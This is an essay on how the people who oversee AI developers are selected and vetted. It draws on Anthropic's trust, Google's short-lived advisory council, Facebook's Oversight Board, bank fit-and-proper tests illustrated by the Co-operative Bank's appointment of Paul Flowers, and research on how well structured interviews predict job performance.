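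Employees have a good claim to some say, because they know the company better than any trustee and because four or five people who choose their own successors could go badly wrong. OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision in 2023 without a formal vote, so it may be wiser to give employees a recognised way to object before a crisis. But employees who own shares have a financial stake in the company's decisions. A designated director who wanted to delay a very profitable model might have trouble winning their votes, and the trustees might then nominate someone less demanding to avoid a fight.

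Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic disclosed a version of this in 2023, when it described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that this reflects growing experience and a growing need for commitment. There should be a way to fix an untested trust, but the people who can change this one include those it is supposed to restrain.

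Outside investors will find it very hard to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma reports that they must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year before they sue, and keep it until the case ends. At the $1.5 trillion valuation KSL reported before the offering, a tenth of the company would be worth $150 billion. The stake would cost somewhat less because some shares carry no votes, but hardly any investor could afford it. By contrast, stockholders with $2 million of shares can sue a listed public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties.

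The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can each enforce the agreement. In practice, if management ignored the trust, the public would have to rely on a trustee willing to sue Anthropic. Candidates for trustee should have to say when they would sue, and interviewers should check whether they have ever opposed an organisation that had appointed them.

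## Outside councils at Google and Meta

In 2019, Google recruited eight outsiders to advise it on AI, and one of the qualities it wanted was willingness to criticise the company. It cancelled their council nine days after announcing it. Facebook, now Meta, moved much more slowly, taking 18 months after announcing its Oversight Board to name the first members. The board decides whether disputed posts stay on Facebook and Instagram. It does not supervise AI models, but Facebook explained how it chose the members far more fully than OpenAI or Anthropic has explained its own choices.

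### Google's eight advisers

*An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) introduced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on 26 March 2019. Its members were to meet four times that year to discuss difficult questions under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition.

| Member | Position in March 2019 |
|---|---|
| Alessandro Acquisti | Economist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies privacy |
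| Bubacarr Bah | Mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences |
| Joanna Bryson | AI and psychology researcher at the University of Bath |
| William Burns | Former US deputy secretary of state, head of a foreign policy think tank |
| Luciano Floridi | Philosopher of digital ethics at the University of Oxford |
| Dyan Gibbens | Chief executive of Trumbull, a drone and automation company |
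| Kay Coles James | President of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank |
| De Kai | Language technology researcher at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology |

Walker did not explain why Google had picked these eight. One of them, Bryson (2019), later wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* that Google had said it wanted people who knew things its own staff did not, differed widely from one another, and would say exactly what they thought. Google also wanted them to listen and change their minds when they learned something new.

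The last of these is close to judgment and worth looking for, but Bryson describes no interview or exercise in which Google checked for it. The biographies that Google (2019) published are evidence of reputation and expertise. They list professorships, books and prizes, and Acquisti's includes the number of views his TED talk had received.

The members had not vetted each other either. Bryson recalls that an email "finally revealed" the other names, but she was too busy to look at it straight away. Once the council was under attack, she spoke to the members she did not know, or to people in their fields, which would have been more useful before Google announced the council. She concluded that Google had got the outspoken group it wanted.

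### The petition and the cancellation

Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, saying the council was not the right forum for him. Two days later, Google employees started a petition to remove James. More than 500 had signed by late that morning, according to Bloomberg's *Google AI Ethics Council Is Falling Apart After a Week*. By the end of the afternoon, 855 employees and 143 people from outside the company had signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). More than 2,300 employees eventually signed.

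Floridi, a council member, said it was "a grave error" to ask for James's advice and hoped she would resign, according to Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019). Axios' *Google ends controversial AI advisory board* (2019) cited a source who said Google planned to keep her. On 4 April Google instead ended the whole council, before the members had held a formal meeting, as VentureBeat's *Google's ethics council barely lasted a week* noted.

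### What the critics objected to

The petition was about James's views. The Heritage Foundation had argued against legal protections for gay and transgender people and took a hard line on immigration. The employees argued that AI systems tend to fail people in these groups, and that the council should have put representatives of vulnerable communities at its centre. Some critics also wanted Gibbens removed because she and her co-founders had worked on military drones.

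James (2019) replied in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* that she had wanted to offer a conservative perspective and test her thinking against people who disagreed with her. She said the other members had lost the chance to question her about her views.

James has a point about range of opinion. Google's products affect conservatives too, and a council that leaves them out will miss some objections and persuade fewer people. But Google seems to have wanted her partly to persuade people. Bryson wrote on Twitter that when she had questioned some of Google's associations, the company had said it needed diversity to be convincing to society broadly, including the Republican Party. That is a reason to appoint a conservative, but not James in particular. Google could have looked for a conservative who had worked on privacy or facial recognition, which would have given it a better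 answer for its staff.

Other critics objected to how Google chose the council rather than to particular members. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University complained that Google had announced the council without giving the selection criteria. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly, thought it looked like a list of "some important people we know", with only one philosopher on it. Bryson answers that Google never called it an ethics board, and that the members were supposed to know different things.

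The council also lacked the power to veto anything, and Raicu doubted that four meetings a year could change the direction of products that Google was developing so quickly. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said that such a group must be able to reject projects. Bryson agrees that Google never meant the council to control the company, but she thinks the council could have done some good. Google had asked the members to spend a day "stress testing" a draft policy on face recognition, and she believes they would have tested it well.

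Removing James would have satisfied many of the petition's signers, but it would not have supplied the missing criteria or veto. A more thorough background check would not have helped, because her views were public and Google had chosen her for them. Google seems to have lacked a plan for the reaction. Staff protests had already led it to abandon a military drone project, so it had good reason to expect trouble and to decide beforehand whether it would stand by her.

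### How Facebook chose the Oversight Board

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the idea in November 2018. The company then asked the public how the board should work. Facebook (2019) reports that more than 650 people from 88 countries came to workshops and smaller meetings, and that 1,206 filled in an online questionnaire.

People disagreed about who should sit on Facebook's Oversight Board. Some wanted famous names to give it credibility, while others wanted working experts with time for the job. Many disliked the idea of Facebook choosing the members, but an independent selection committee would still have left Facebook "picking the pickers". An election among users was not promising either, since only 0.32% took part when Facebook let users vote on its terms of service in 2009 (Klonick, 2021, *Inside the Making of Facebook's Supreme Court*).

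The final charter was a compromise, which Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) sets out alongside the public's comments. Facebook alone would choose a few co-chairs, and then Facebook and the co-chairs would jointly choose the other early members. After that, a committee of the board would choose new members.

According to *Oversight Board Membership Selection Process* (Harris, 2019), Facebook collected names from the consultation, search firms and a public website, which brought in thousands of nominations. The law firm Jenner & Block then screened people for conflicts of interest, looking for current and former Facebook employees, their spouses, government officials, lobbyists, senior party figures and large shareholders. Harris does not mention references or a search of candidates' past conduct, so this was a check of independence rather than a full background check.

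Facebook interviewed candidates with help from the search firm Heidrick & Struggles, using criteria in a written guide. These included experience deliberating with an open mind and skill at explaining decisions based on a set of policies. Facebook also reviewed the mix of regions, professions, religions and political views, and said it would consider constructive critics of the company.

The Oversight Board's first four co-chairs were Jamal Greene and Michael McConnell, both American law professors; Catalina Botero Marino, a Colombian expert on free expression; and Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark. They and Facebook interviewed and approved 16 more members, and the board introduced all 20 in May 2020. The membership was less global than the consultation. A quarter of the members came from the US and a fifth from Europe, according to Computer Weekly's *Facebook announces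 oversight board members*.

The trustees of a separate trust formally appoint the Oversight Board's members and can remove them for breaking a code of conduct, but not for their decisions about posts. Facebook cannot remove members or take back the $130 million it gave the trust. Google's advisers had no comparable protection, and Google could abolish their council by adding a note to a blog post.

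### Why a similar row did not sink the board

Some Facebook employees objected to McConnell, much as Google employees had objected to James. Klonick reported that McConnell, a retired judge appointed by George W. Bush, had argued in a 2000 Supreme Court case for the Boy Scouts' right to turn away gay people. Zoe Darmé, who had run the consultation and had since left the company, asked whether someone who had argued such a case could really sit on the board. Brent Harris, who led the team that built the board, said that most of the world is much more conservative than Facebook's home town.

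McConnell kept his seat. Facebook had prepared for this kind of dispute. It had said a year earlier that it wanted a range of political views on the board, and in *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (2020) it predicted that people would criticise the choice of members. McConnell was also qualified for the work, because a former judge is used to applying written rules to disputed cases.

The slow process did not prevent the anger, and it is hard to tell from only two councils how much it helped. The legal protection probably mattered more, because once the trustees had appointed McConnell, Facebook could not give in to its staff.

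### Membership and independence after the first terms

The Oversight Board (2023) announced that 17 of the members appointed in 2020 had begun second three-year terms that April. A committee of members had run the reviews without Meta. Greene had left in January, and the remaining co-chairs replaced him with Evelyn Aswad, a human rights law expert already on the board. Maina Kiai, another original member, was also leaving.

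The members told Meta that 26 was a better size for the board than the 40 Facebook had planned. Meta was to give up its part in choosing members after two more appointments, earlier than under its 2020 plan, which had it sharing the choice until the board reached 40. This is good evidence that the members had become independent of Meta in the board's first three years, but weaker evidence that Facebook had chosen them well, since people are likely to be generous when reviewing colleagues they work with every week. A board that picks its own successors, as Anthropic's trust does, may also keep picking similar people. Lauren Rivera of Northwestern University had warned Facebook's team about this in 2019.

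Independent members can still have little power. When the board started work, users could appeal only if Facebook had taken a post down, not if it had left a harmful one up. The company had to follow the board's ruling on a post, but not its recommendations about policy. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it gave the board, but the money protects the board only until it runs out.

### Trial cases

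Facebook also watched possible members deliberate in workshops. Klonick explains in *The Facebook Oversight Board* that the first workshop, in Singapore, began badly because the participants expected Facebook to tell them what the board would be. The organisers rebuilt the programme around two hypothetical cases and repeated it in Delhi, Nairobi, Mexico City, New York and Berlin. Each table of about nine people acted as a panel of the future board. They read a case and Facebook's rules, voted on whether the post should stay up, discussed it for a few hours and voted again.

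One case was a yearbook photo of a smiling girl with a thought bubble that read "Kill All Men". Facebook had removed it as hate speech. In New York 60% of participants voted to restore it, but in Nairobi only 40% did. Darmé suspected that people who live with a weaker rule of law take such threats more seriously, though Klonick thinks the full explanation is probably more complicated.

A difference of this size matters a lot on a small panel. Five people picked at random from the New York room and voting independently would have a 68% chance of restoring the post, compared with 32% for five people from Nairobi. No later event will show which panel was right, so it is reasonable to choose a speech board partly for its range of opinion. This argument is weaker for people deciding whether a model's safeguards work, which is mostly a question of fact, than for people deciding how much risk the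 public should have to accept.

The simulations also tested the board's design. Some people wanted the board to write all of Facebook's policies, so the organisers had participants try. Darmé said they "never actually wrote a policy". This was useful to learn before giving anyone that job, but it also suited Facebook, which was nervous about how powerful the board might become.

Facebook employees sat at the tables and noted who listened, who showed insight, who coped with hostile opinions and who was open to changing their mind. Harris later called the consultation "maybe Facebook's first true global recruiting process". Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor who took part in New York, said Facebook had never called him.

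This is much better evidence than a biography, because the employees saw people doing something close to the work. But they were mostly judging temperament. Someone who changes their vote after a discussion may have an open mind or may have given in to a louder neighbour, and the vote doesn't show which. The employees also worked for the company the board would overrule, and the head of the search said members needed to be "team players", so they might have marked down a stubborn person who was right. Asking participants to write down their reasons before and after the discussion would have helped, since explaining decisions is a large part of a member's job.

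Google planned to have the council work on its face recognition policy after the appointments, but the same exercise would have been a suitable way to choose members. If Google had first invited 20 or 30 people to spend a day on the policy, it could have seen who found the flaws and who changed their mind for a good reason. It could also have learned what James would contribute, and used that to answer the employees who asked why she was on the council.

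## How bank regulators vet directors, and the Co-operative Bank failure

No public authority has to approve the people who oversee an AI developer, but in many countries a regulator can refuse a director whom a bank has chosen. Yet in 2010 Britain's regulator approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister who had last worked in a bank in 1972, as chair of the Co-operative Bank. Three years later the bank announced that it was £1.5 billion short of capital, the funds that absorb a bank's losses before depositors and other creditors lose money.

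### The European fit-and-proper test

A fit-and-proper test checks whether someone is suitable to help run a bank. In the euro area, a bank selects its own candidate and then sends a file to the national supervisor, according to the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks. The test has five criteria.

| Criterion | What supervisors ask |
|---|---|
| Experience | Does the candidate have the knowledge and practical ability for this role? |
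| Reputation | Is there a criminal record, a pending legal case or a history of tax or administrative irregularities? |
| Conflicts of interest and independence of mind | Does the candidate have interests that could get in the way of objective decisions? |
| Time commitment | Can the candidate give the role enough time? |
| Collective suitability | What would the candidate add to the board as a whole? |

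None of these is a direct test of judgment. Independence of mind comes closest, but a person with no conflicting interests can still give way to a forceful chief executive.

PwC Legal reports that the ECB received 1,557 of these cases in 2024, about six every working day, and attached extra requirements to its approvals more often. Some regulators have less power. *Bank boards* (2020), a survey of 19 jurisdictions, found that regulators in all of them set criteria, but some could not approve candidates or did not have to approve every director in advance.

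In February 2026 the EU's banking authority, the EBA (2026), and its counterpart for securities markets began consulting on stricter guidelines for these assessments. Some supervisors assess directors only after they have taken their seats. Under the proposals, large banks in those countries would have to apply beforehand, according to The Brussels Times' *EU regulators tighten scrutiny on top financial leaders* (2026). This change is sensible because turning down a candidate is much easier than removing a sitting director.

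### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

Flowers went through an older British system, the Approved Persons Regime. Its replacement for banks has three parts: the senior managers regime, the certification regime and the conduct rules (Frost, *FCA and Treasury consult on senior managers regime reform*). Regulators approve people for the most senior posts, including the chair of the board. Each appointee has a written statement of responsibilities, so the regulator knows whom to question when something goes wrong. Banks must certify every year that staff in other important posts are fit to hold them.

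The UK is now loosening this system, and ministers and regulators want to halve its burden, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). The first changes, most of which took effect on 24 April 2026, cover matters such as criminal record checks and references (FCA's *PS26/6* (2026)). The second set needs legislation, which the government announced in May 2026. The legislation would remove the certification regime, with its yearly checks, from statute (Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026)) and let regulators design a less demanding replacement.

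The Transparency Task Force, a campaign group, argued in its *Open Letter to the Dame Meg Hillier MP* (2025) that these concessions would together erode accountability. Regulators say they will preserve it. The FCA (2026), one of the two regulators that run the system, reported that it decided 94.7% of applications within a proposed two-month deadline. Speed helps a bank waiting for a new finance chief, but the figure doesn't measure the quality of the decisions.

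### How the Co-operative Group chose Flowers

The Co-operative Group, a customer-owned business best known for its food shops, owned the bank outright and appointed its chair. According to *Failings in management and governance* (Kelly, 2014), an independent review that the group and the bank commissioned, three group directors formed a panel to select the chair. None had any banking experience apart from sitting on the bank's own board. They invited applications only from existing directors of the group and the bank, and four people applied.

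The panel referred candidates to the Walker Review, a government-commissioned report on how banks should be run. The review listed two desirable qualities in a bank's chair: the ability to lead a board, and substantial experience as a senior executive in finance. Only one candidate, Rodney Baker-Bates, clearly had both. He had worked in financial services for more than 40 years.

Flowers had little banking experience, even by his own account. He told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Project Verde* (2013) hearings that he had worked for a bank for four years after leaving school and had passed some of the Institute of Bankers' exams. The committee later judged him an unreliable witness because he had contradicted himself on another subject, but he had little reason to understate his qualifications.

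The panel interviewed the candidates, consulted other directors and set a psychometric test, a standardised assessment of personality or ability. Baker-Bates recalled at a later hearing that his interview was mostly about his knowledge of the co-operative movement, and that nobody asked for references (Treasury Committee, *Project Verde*, 2014). The panel unanimously recommended Flowers. The group's board accepted the recommendation without interviewing anyone, questioning the findings or voting. In the same year, it made candidates for chair of its food business give presentations and answer directors' questions, then voted anonymously. Kelly asked why the two processes differed and got no explanation.

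### How much the psychometric test mattered

The evidence that the psychometric test decided the appointment is second-hand, since it comes from two of the bank's directors who were not on the panel. When an MP asked Baker-Bates why Flowers had beaten him, he said he "was told afterwards" that Flowers had done very well in the test. David Davies, who had seen the scores, called Flowers "a clear winner", although a couple of the scores had worried him.

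Davies also gave a different reason. The group had told the bank's board that it chose Flowers mainly for his leadership, and that the Walker Review put leadership first if a candidate could not offer both qualities. Kelly suspected the panel cared a great deal about having a champion of the co-operative movement. He also thought it might have been reluctant to pick Baker-Bates because Baker-Bates, like the bank's chief executive, had come from the Britannia Building Society, a mortgage lender that merged with the bank in 2009.

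The test probably helped Flowers, and it may have measured a real ability to lead. In a review of the board later in 2010, his colleagues rated him highly, and people told Kelly that he chaired meetings effectively. But a good leadership score does not show that someone understands a bank's finances, and the panel could have found out without a test that Flowers had little experience of them.

### The regulator's interview

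When Flowers joined the bank's board as an ordinary director in 2009, two relatively junior employees of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, interviewed him. Clive Adamson, who ran the division that supervised the bank, read their note and decided to meet Flowers himself before Flowers became chair, though the rules did not require it. According to Adamson's evidence in the Treasury Committee's *Project Verde* (2014), he and two colleagues saw Flowers once, for 60 to 90 minutes.

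Adamson placed this meeting in May 2010, but that must be wrong if the meeting came before the appointment, because Kelly cites an approval letter of 19 March and Flowers said he became chair in April. Baker-Bates remembered the group's panel interviewing Flowers on 24 February and the bank's board hearing the result the next day, so the FSA probably met him within the following three weeks.

Adamson and Flowers discussed how Flowers would run the board and work with the chief executive, and the bank's main problems, including its capital. Adamson thought Flowers understood the issues in general, and both men accepted that Flowers did not know the technical detail. Adamson said, when asked, that he had not seen anyone else so ignorant of technical matters appointed at a financial institution. He approved Flowers anyway because the merger had left the bank with a 22-member board, and he wanted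 someone who could control it.

Baker-Bates, the defeated candidate, had also given Flowers tutorials before the interview. In November 2013, Flowers told MPs that the bank had assets of just over £3 billion, when its accounts showed about £47 billion. Adamson insisted that Flowers had been much more articulate when they met. This may well be true, since a candidate who has just had lessons can talk sensibly about capital for an hour without being able to use that knowledge in the job.

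### A condition that nobody enforced

At the meeting, Adamson and Flowers agreed that the bank would have two deputy chairs with financial experience. Baker-Bates became deputy chair for banking and Davies for insurance. Adamson told MPs that this was a mutual agreement and not a formal condition of approval. The approval letter, as Kelly quotes it, noted only that there "may be areas of more technical knowledge" that would benefit Flowers.

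Because of this informality, neither deputy knew that the FSA had wanted them there. Flowers presented their appointment to the board as his own idea, and Davies took this as an encouraging sign that the new chair knew his limits. Both deputies said they never discussed Flowers's performance with the regulator, and Adamson did not meet either of them until Baker-Bates came to see him in 2012.

By then the bank was trying to buy 632 branches from Lloyds, a much larger bank, in a deal called Project Verde. Both deputies voted against it in July 2012 but were outvoted. Baker-Bates resigned and told Adamson that the deal was a step too far. Adamson later told MPs that the regulators had already raised the same concerns with the bank, and the Treasury Committee (2014) accepted that the regulators had been right to let the bank try to resolve them. The bank abandoned the purchase in April 2013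 because it did not have enough capital. The deputies had given good advice, but the arrangement did not require the board to follow it.

### The £1.5 billion shortfall

The largest part of the shortfall came from commercial property loans that the bank had acquired with Britannia in August 2009, before Flowers became chair. The bank had allowed £284 million for losses on Britannia's corporate loans, but by June 2013 it had written them down by £802 million. It also lost more than £600 million on a failed computer system and on misconduct such as mis-selling insurance, according to *Independent Review of the Prudential Supervision of The Co-operative Bank Plc* (Zelmer, 2019). Meanwhile, the regulator was demanding more capital. As a result of the rescue, the Co-operative Group no longer owned all of the bank.

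Kelly held the executives responsible for most of the poor decisions, though he called Flowers "a wholly unsuitable person" to chair the board. He thought an experienced banker would have had a much better chance of preventing or reducing some of the problems. That is plausible, but a better chair would still have inherited Britannia's loans, and Kelly concedes that acknowledging the weak capital position earlier might just have brought the crisis forward. The case therefore shows more about how Flowers got the job than about how much harm his appointment did.

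### Which step failed

The criteria were adequate, because the Walker Review recommended financial experience and Flowers didn't have it. The interviews and psychometric test had obvious faults, but better ones would mainly have confirmed that he lacked this experience, which everyone already knew.

The panel and the FSA failed mainly in how they used the information. Both treated a lack of banking knowledge as something that leadership skills or other directors could make up for. The ECB's criterion of collective suitability rests on the same reasoning, which works for many ordinary directors because not every board member needs to be an expert on everything. It works badly for a chair, who has to decide what the board discusses and challenge the chief executive between meetings.

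The mistake lasted three years because there was no later check. The Treasury Committee complained that the old regime was mostly "an initial gateway", and Adamson agreed that the FSA did not formally supervise individuals once it had approved them. But a later check would have had to ask the right questions. The Herald's *Bailey tells MPs Co-op's Flowers pompous* reported that the senior regulator Andrew Bailey thought Flowers had no financial background, while his fellow directors regarded him as effective. A reviewer who asked only those directors would have left Flowers in place, whereas asking him how large the bank was might have revealed more.

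### Whether approval improves boards

The most direct evidence comes from *The importance of the SSM's fitness and propriety work for banks' performance*, a study of European banks from 2014 to 2023. The SSM is the euro area's system of bank supervision. Banks performed worse after appointing people about whom supervisors had raised concerns. The effect came from cases where the concerns were serious enough for supervisors to impose extra measures.

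This suggests that supervisors can recognise some weak candidates, but it does not show that vetting improves boards, because the study covered only people who took up their posts. To measure the benefit of vetting, researchers would also need to know how banks would have done with the candidates supervisors rejected. Struggling banks may also find it harder to attract good directors, so their troubles could explain both the supervisors' concerns and the poor results. If the appointees did cause the harm, the extra measures were not enough to prevent it, much as the two deputies were not enough at the Co-operative Bank.

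Other research supports regulators' criteria for directors more than the vetting itself. Hau and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, describe their earlier finding that German banks with more competent supervisory boards lost less in the financial crisis. A bank could get that benefit by choosing competent directors itself.

The evidence that vetting deters people is better. Adamson said that about one in ten applicants for senior posts withdrew between 2008 and 2011, and about one in five in the next three years, after the FSA had made its process tougher. Formal refusals were very rare because candidates withdrew when they expected to be refused.

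Adamson's figures don't show whether the people who withdrew were the unsuitable ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 applicants are unsuitable. At first ten withdraw, all of them unsuitable, so 10 of the remaining 90 are unsuitable, or about 11%. If a tougher process then drives out the other ten unsuitable applicants, none remain. If it instead drives out a random ten of the 90, perhaps because they dislike the paperwork, the unsuitable share stays at about 11% and the banks have fewer people to choose from.

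### Box-ticking, narrow pools and regulators' mistakes

The Treasury Committee called the old regime "a narrow box-ticking exercise", and Adamson accepted that at least part of it was. The FSA checked criminal records and regulatory history. It saw no evidence that the Co-operative Group had checked whether Flowers was suited to the job. Flowers was approved because a senior official used his discretion, which counts against the usual remedy of relying less on forms and more on expert discretion. A crude rule that every bank chair must have held a senior job in finance would have stopped Flowers.

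Such a rule would also have narrowed the field, and Baker-Bates, the obvious alternative to Flowers, was not an ideal candidate. He had chaired Britannia, whose loans did the most damage, from April 2008 until the merger. He told MPs that Britannia had already been winding down that lending, and in 2014 he was still surprised that the loans had gone bad so late. His judgment on Project Verde was much better. Experience is therefore best treated as a minimum requirement. The field was narrow largely because the group had invited only its own people to apply. In June 2013 the bank appointed Richard Pym, an independent chair with extensive banking experience.

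Regulators also make mistakes, sometimes because they want something other than the best board. Zelmer found that the FSA approved the Britannia merger knowing that the combined bank would have weaknesses and might need more capital. It feared that Britannia's failure could destroy confidence in similar lenders. It did not examine whether the Co-operative Bank had investigated Britannia thoroughly, and it insisted on limiting the bank's freedom to withdraw from the merger. A year later it wanted a chair who could manage the oversized board the merger had produced. Regulators also depend on what banks tell them, and the Bank of England's *PRA censures Co-operative Bank for serious risk management and transparency failings* (2015) records that the Co-operative Bank was not open with them.

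The best reply to these objections is that two fallible checks are better than one, but only if they are reasonably independent. If a company and a regulator each miss 20% of unsuitable candidates and make their mistakes independently, only 4% get past both. If the regulator trusts the company's choice, 20% still get through. At the Co-operative Bank, the FSA expected the group to have done its own checks, and Flowers later defended his appointment by pointing to the FSA's approval.

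### What would differ for AI developers

The closest thing to outside approval at an AI lab is the agreement in which two attorneys general set conditions for OpenAI's safety committee. Those conditions concern independence more than competence. A licensing authority could go further, but it could not copy the banking test without changes.

The experience criterion would cause the most trouble. Thousands of people have held senior jobs in banks, so a regulator can demand that background and still have enough candidates to choose from. Far fewer have worked closely on the safety of the most capable AI models, and many of them did so at the labs they would be overseeing. A strict rule would therefore favour people with conflicts of interest. Testing knowledge directly would be better, for instance by giving candidates an unfamiliar safety evaluation and asking what it does and does not establish.

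An AI authority would also have far fewer cases to learn from. The ECB assesses more candidates in a year than the leading labs are likely to appoint in decades, so it can compare its concerns about candidates with what happened later. Bank supervisors also visit banks, read board papers and meet directors after approving them. An AI authority that only approved appointments would repeat the weakness of the old British system. The government behind it might also have reasons to prefer particular overseers, especially if it buys the lab's models or wants the country's AI industry to move faster than its rivals.

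A lab could get some of the benefit without a new law by giving an outside body a contractual right to refuse candidates. The body would have to be free to refuse without losing its contract, and the lab would have to publish the criteria so that others could spot exceptions. Some exceptions will be reasonable. For example, OpenAI's safety committee might want a member with little technical knowledge because its chair, Zico Kolter, already has it. The outside body should then put in writing that its approval depends on Kolter, tell him so, and ask him a year later whether the arrangement is working.

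## What structured interviews and tests predict

Paul Flowers became chair of the Co-operative Bank after an interview and a psychometric test, but one bad appointment is weak evidence about either method. Since the early 1900s, psychologists have run thousands of studies comparing how people did in hiring assessments with how they later performed in the job.

### How a validity study works

A predictive study scores job applicants and measures their performance later, usually by asking supervisors. In a concurrent study, researchers test current employees and collect supervisors' ratings at about the same time. Concurrent studies are quicker, and they make up about 80% of the studies in the field's main reviews (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*).

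Most studies of selection methods are small, usually with 40 to 70 employees, according to *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998). If a method's true validity is 0.42, 95% of studies with 50 people will find a validity between about 0.16 and 0.63. Early results varied so much that researchers came to believe a test's validity differed between workplaces for reasons too subtle to detect. In the late 1970s Schmidt and Hunter showed that most of the variation came from chance and measurement error. Psychologists then began to average the results of many studies in meta-analyses.

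Supervisors' ratings contain errors too. Two supervisors often disagree about the same employee, which lowers the correlation even if the test is good. Reviewers compensate by dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, a measure of agreement between raters that runs from 0 to 1. With a reliability of 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.32. Many reviewers also correct for range restriction, though psychologists still disagree about that correction.

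### The main estimates

Schmidt and Hunter used 85 years of research to estimate how well 19 hiring methods predict job performance. They concluded that cognitive ability tests were the best predictor among the methods an employer could use for any job. In 2022, Paul Sackett and three colleagues published revised estimates, which were lower for most methods and changed the ranking.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Value exceeded in about nine settings out of ten | Chance of picking the better of two candidates (2022 estimate) |
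|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 60% |
| Situational judgment test | Not included | 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.13 | 58% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

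In a situational judgment test, candidates are given a problem at work and choose or rate possible responses. These tests predict job performance less well than methods in which candidates do part of the job, show what they know about it or describe how they have done it. Years of experience barely predict performance, though this measure doesn't capture what the person did in those years.

The revision lowered the estimated validity of structured interviews but strengthened the case for structure, because their lead over unstructured interviews grew from 0.13 to 0.23. In the middle 80% of settings, the validity of structured interviews ranges from 0.18 to 0.66, and those near the bottom of that range predict no better than an average unstructured interview. Huffcutt and Murphy, who research interviews, welcomed the method's first-place ranking in *Structured interviews* but drew attention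 to this spread.

### From a correlation to a choice

A panel that chooses the higher scorer of two randomly chosen candidates will pick the better performer about 64% of the time if it uses a structured interview with a validity of 0.42, compared with 56% for an unstructured one at 0.19. These figures assume that scores and performance both follow a bell curve, in which case the probability of picking the better performer is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the validity. This probability rises from 50% at r = 0 to 100% at r = 1.

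Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, favour presenting validities as probabilities. This makes sense because the share of variation explained can make a selection method sound less useful than it is. Recruiting News Network's *Are Job Interviews Failing Us* (2024) reported that interviews explained only 9% of the variation in job performance in a meta-analysis by Wingate, Bourdage and Steel (2025), *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs*. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so 9% means a validity of 0.3, and a method with that validity picks the better of two candidates 60% of the time.

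The gain is larger with more candidates. The highest of ten scores drawn from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Only a fraction r of that advantage carries over to performance, so the expected gain from choosing the top scorer is about 1.54r standard deviations. For a structured interview this is 0.65, a level of performance above that of about 74% of the candidates. For an unstructured interview it is 0.29, which is above about 61%.

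Schmidt and Hunter also express this gain in terms of output. They put one standard deviation of performance in managerial and professional jobs at 48% of average output. Someone chosen by structured interview would then produce about 31% more than someone chosen at random, and someone chosen by unstructured interview about 14% more. Nobody can count an overseer's output, but these figures show that even a modest correlation can substantially improve the performance of the people chosen.

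A better interview can also help more than a longer list of candidates. The top scorer of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so structured interviews with three people give an expected gain of 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 from unstructured interviews with ten. Both figures assume that the candidates are a random sample of the same pool. If a search firm has already narrowed the field to very similar people, the choice among them matters less and they will be harder to tell apart in an interview.

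### The dispute over range restriction

Reviewers correct for range restriction with a formula that raises the observed correlation. The less scores vary among employees compared with applicants, the larger the increase. For cognitive ability, Hunter estimated that the standard deviation among employees was 0.67 times that among applicants. With that ratio, a standard formula raises a correlation of 0.30 to 0.42. With a ratio of 0.86, which Sackett and colleagues derived from a later reanalysis of the same data, the formula raises it to 0.34.

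Few studies report how much applicants' scores varied, so reviewers had usually taken the average ratio of employees' variation to applicants' variation from the studies that did and applied it to all the others. Sackett and colleagues object that these ratios come mostly from predictive studies, in which the employer may have used the test to choose people. In a concurrent study, the employees got their jobs some other way. If a company hires by interview and a researcher later gives the staff a knowledge test, the interviews will have excluded people with little knowledge only to the extent that such people interview badly. Sackett and colleagues calculate that this greatly narrows the range of test scores only if interview and test scores correlate above about 0.70 and the company hired a tenth of applicants or fewer. Where they had no good information about how much hiring had narrowed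 the range, they made no correction.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) criticized the revision in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*. They argued that very high correlations between methods are not implausible, that many employers hire fewer than 30% of applicants, and that the revision used a formula that understates the problem. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, added that a lack of information about restriction doesn't mean there was none. They are right, because making no correction amounts to estimating that there was no restriction. They would start with the spread of scores in the national workforce and reduce it somewhat, because applicants for one job are more alike than workers in general.

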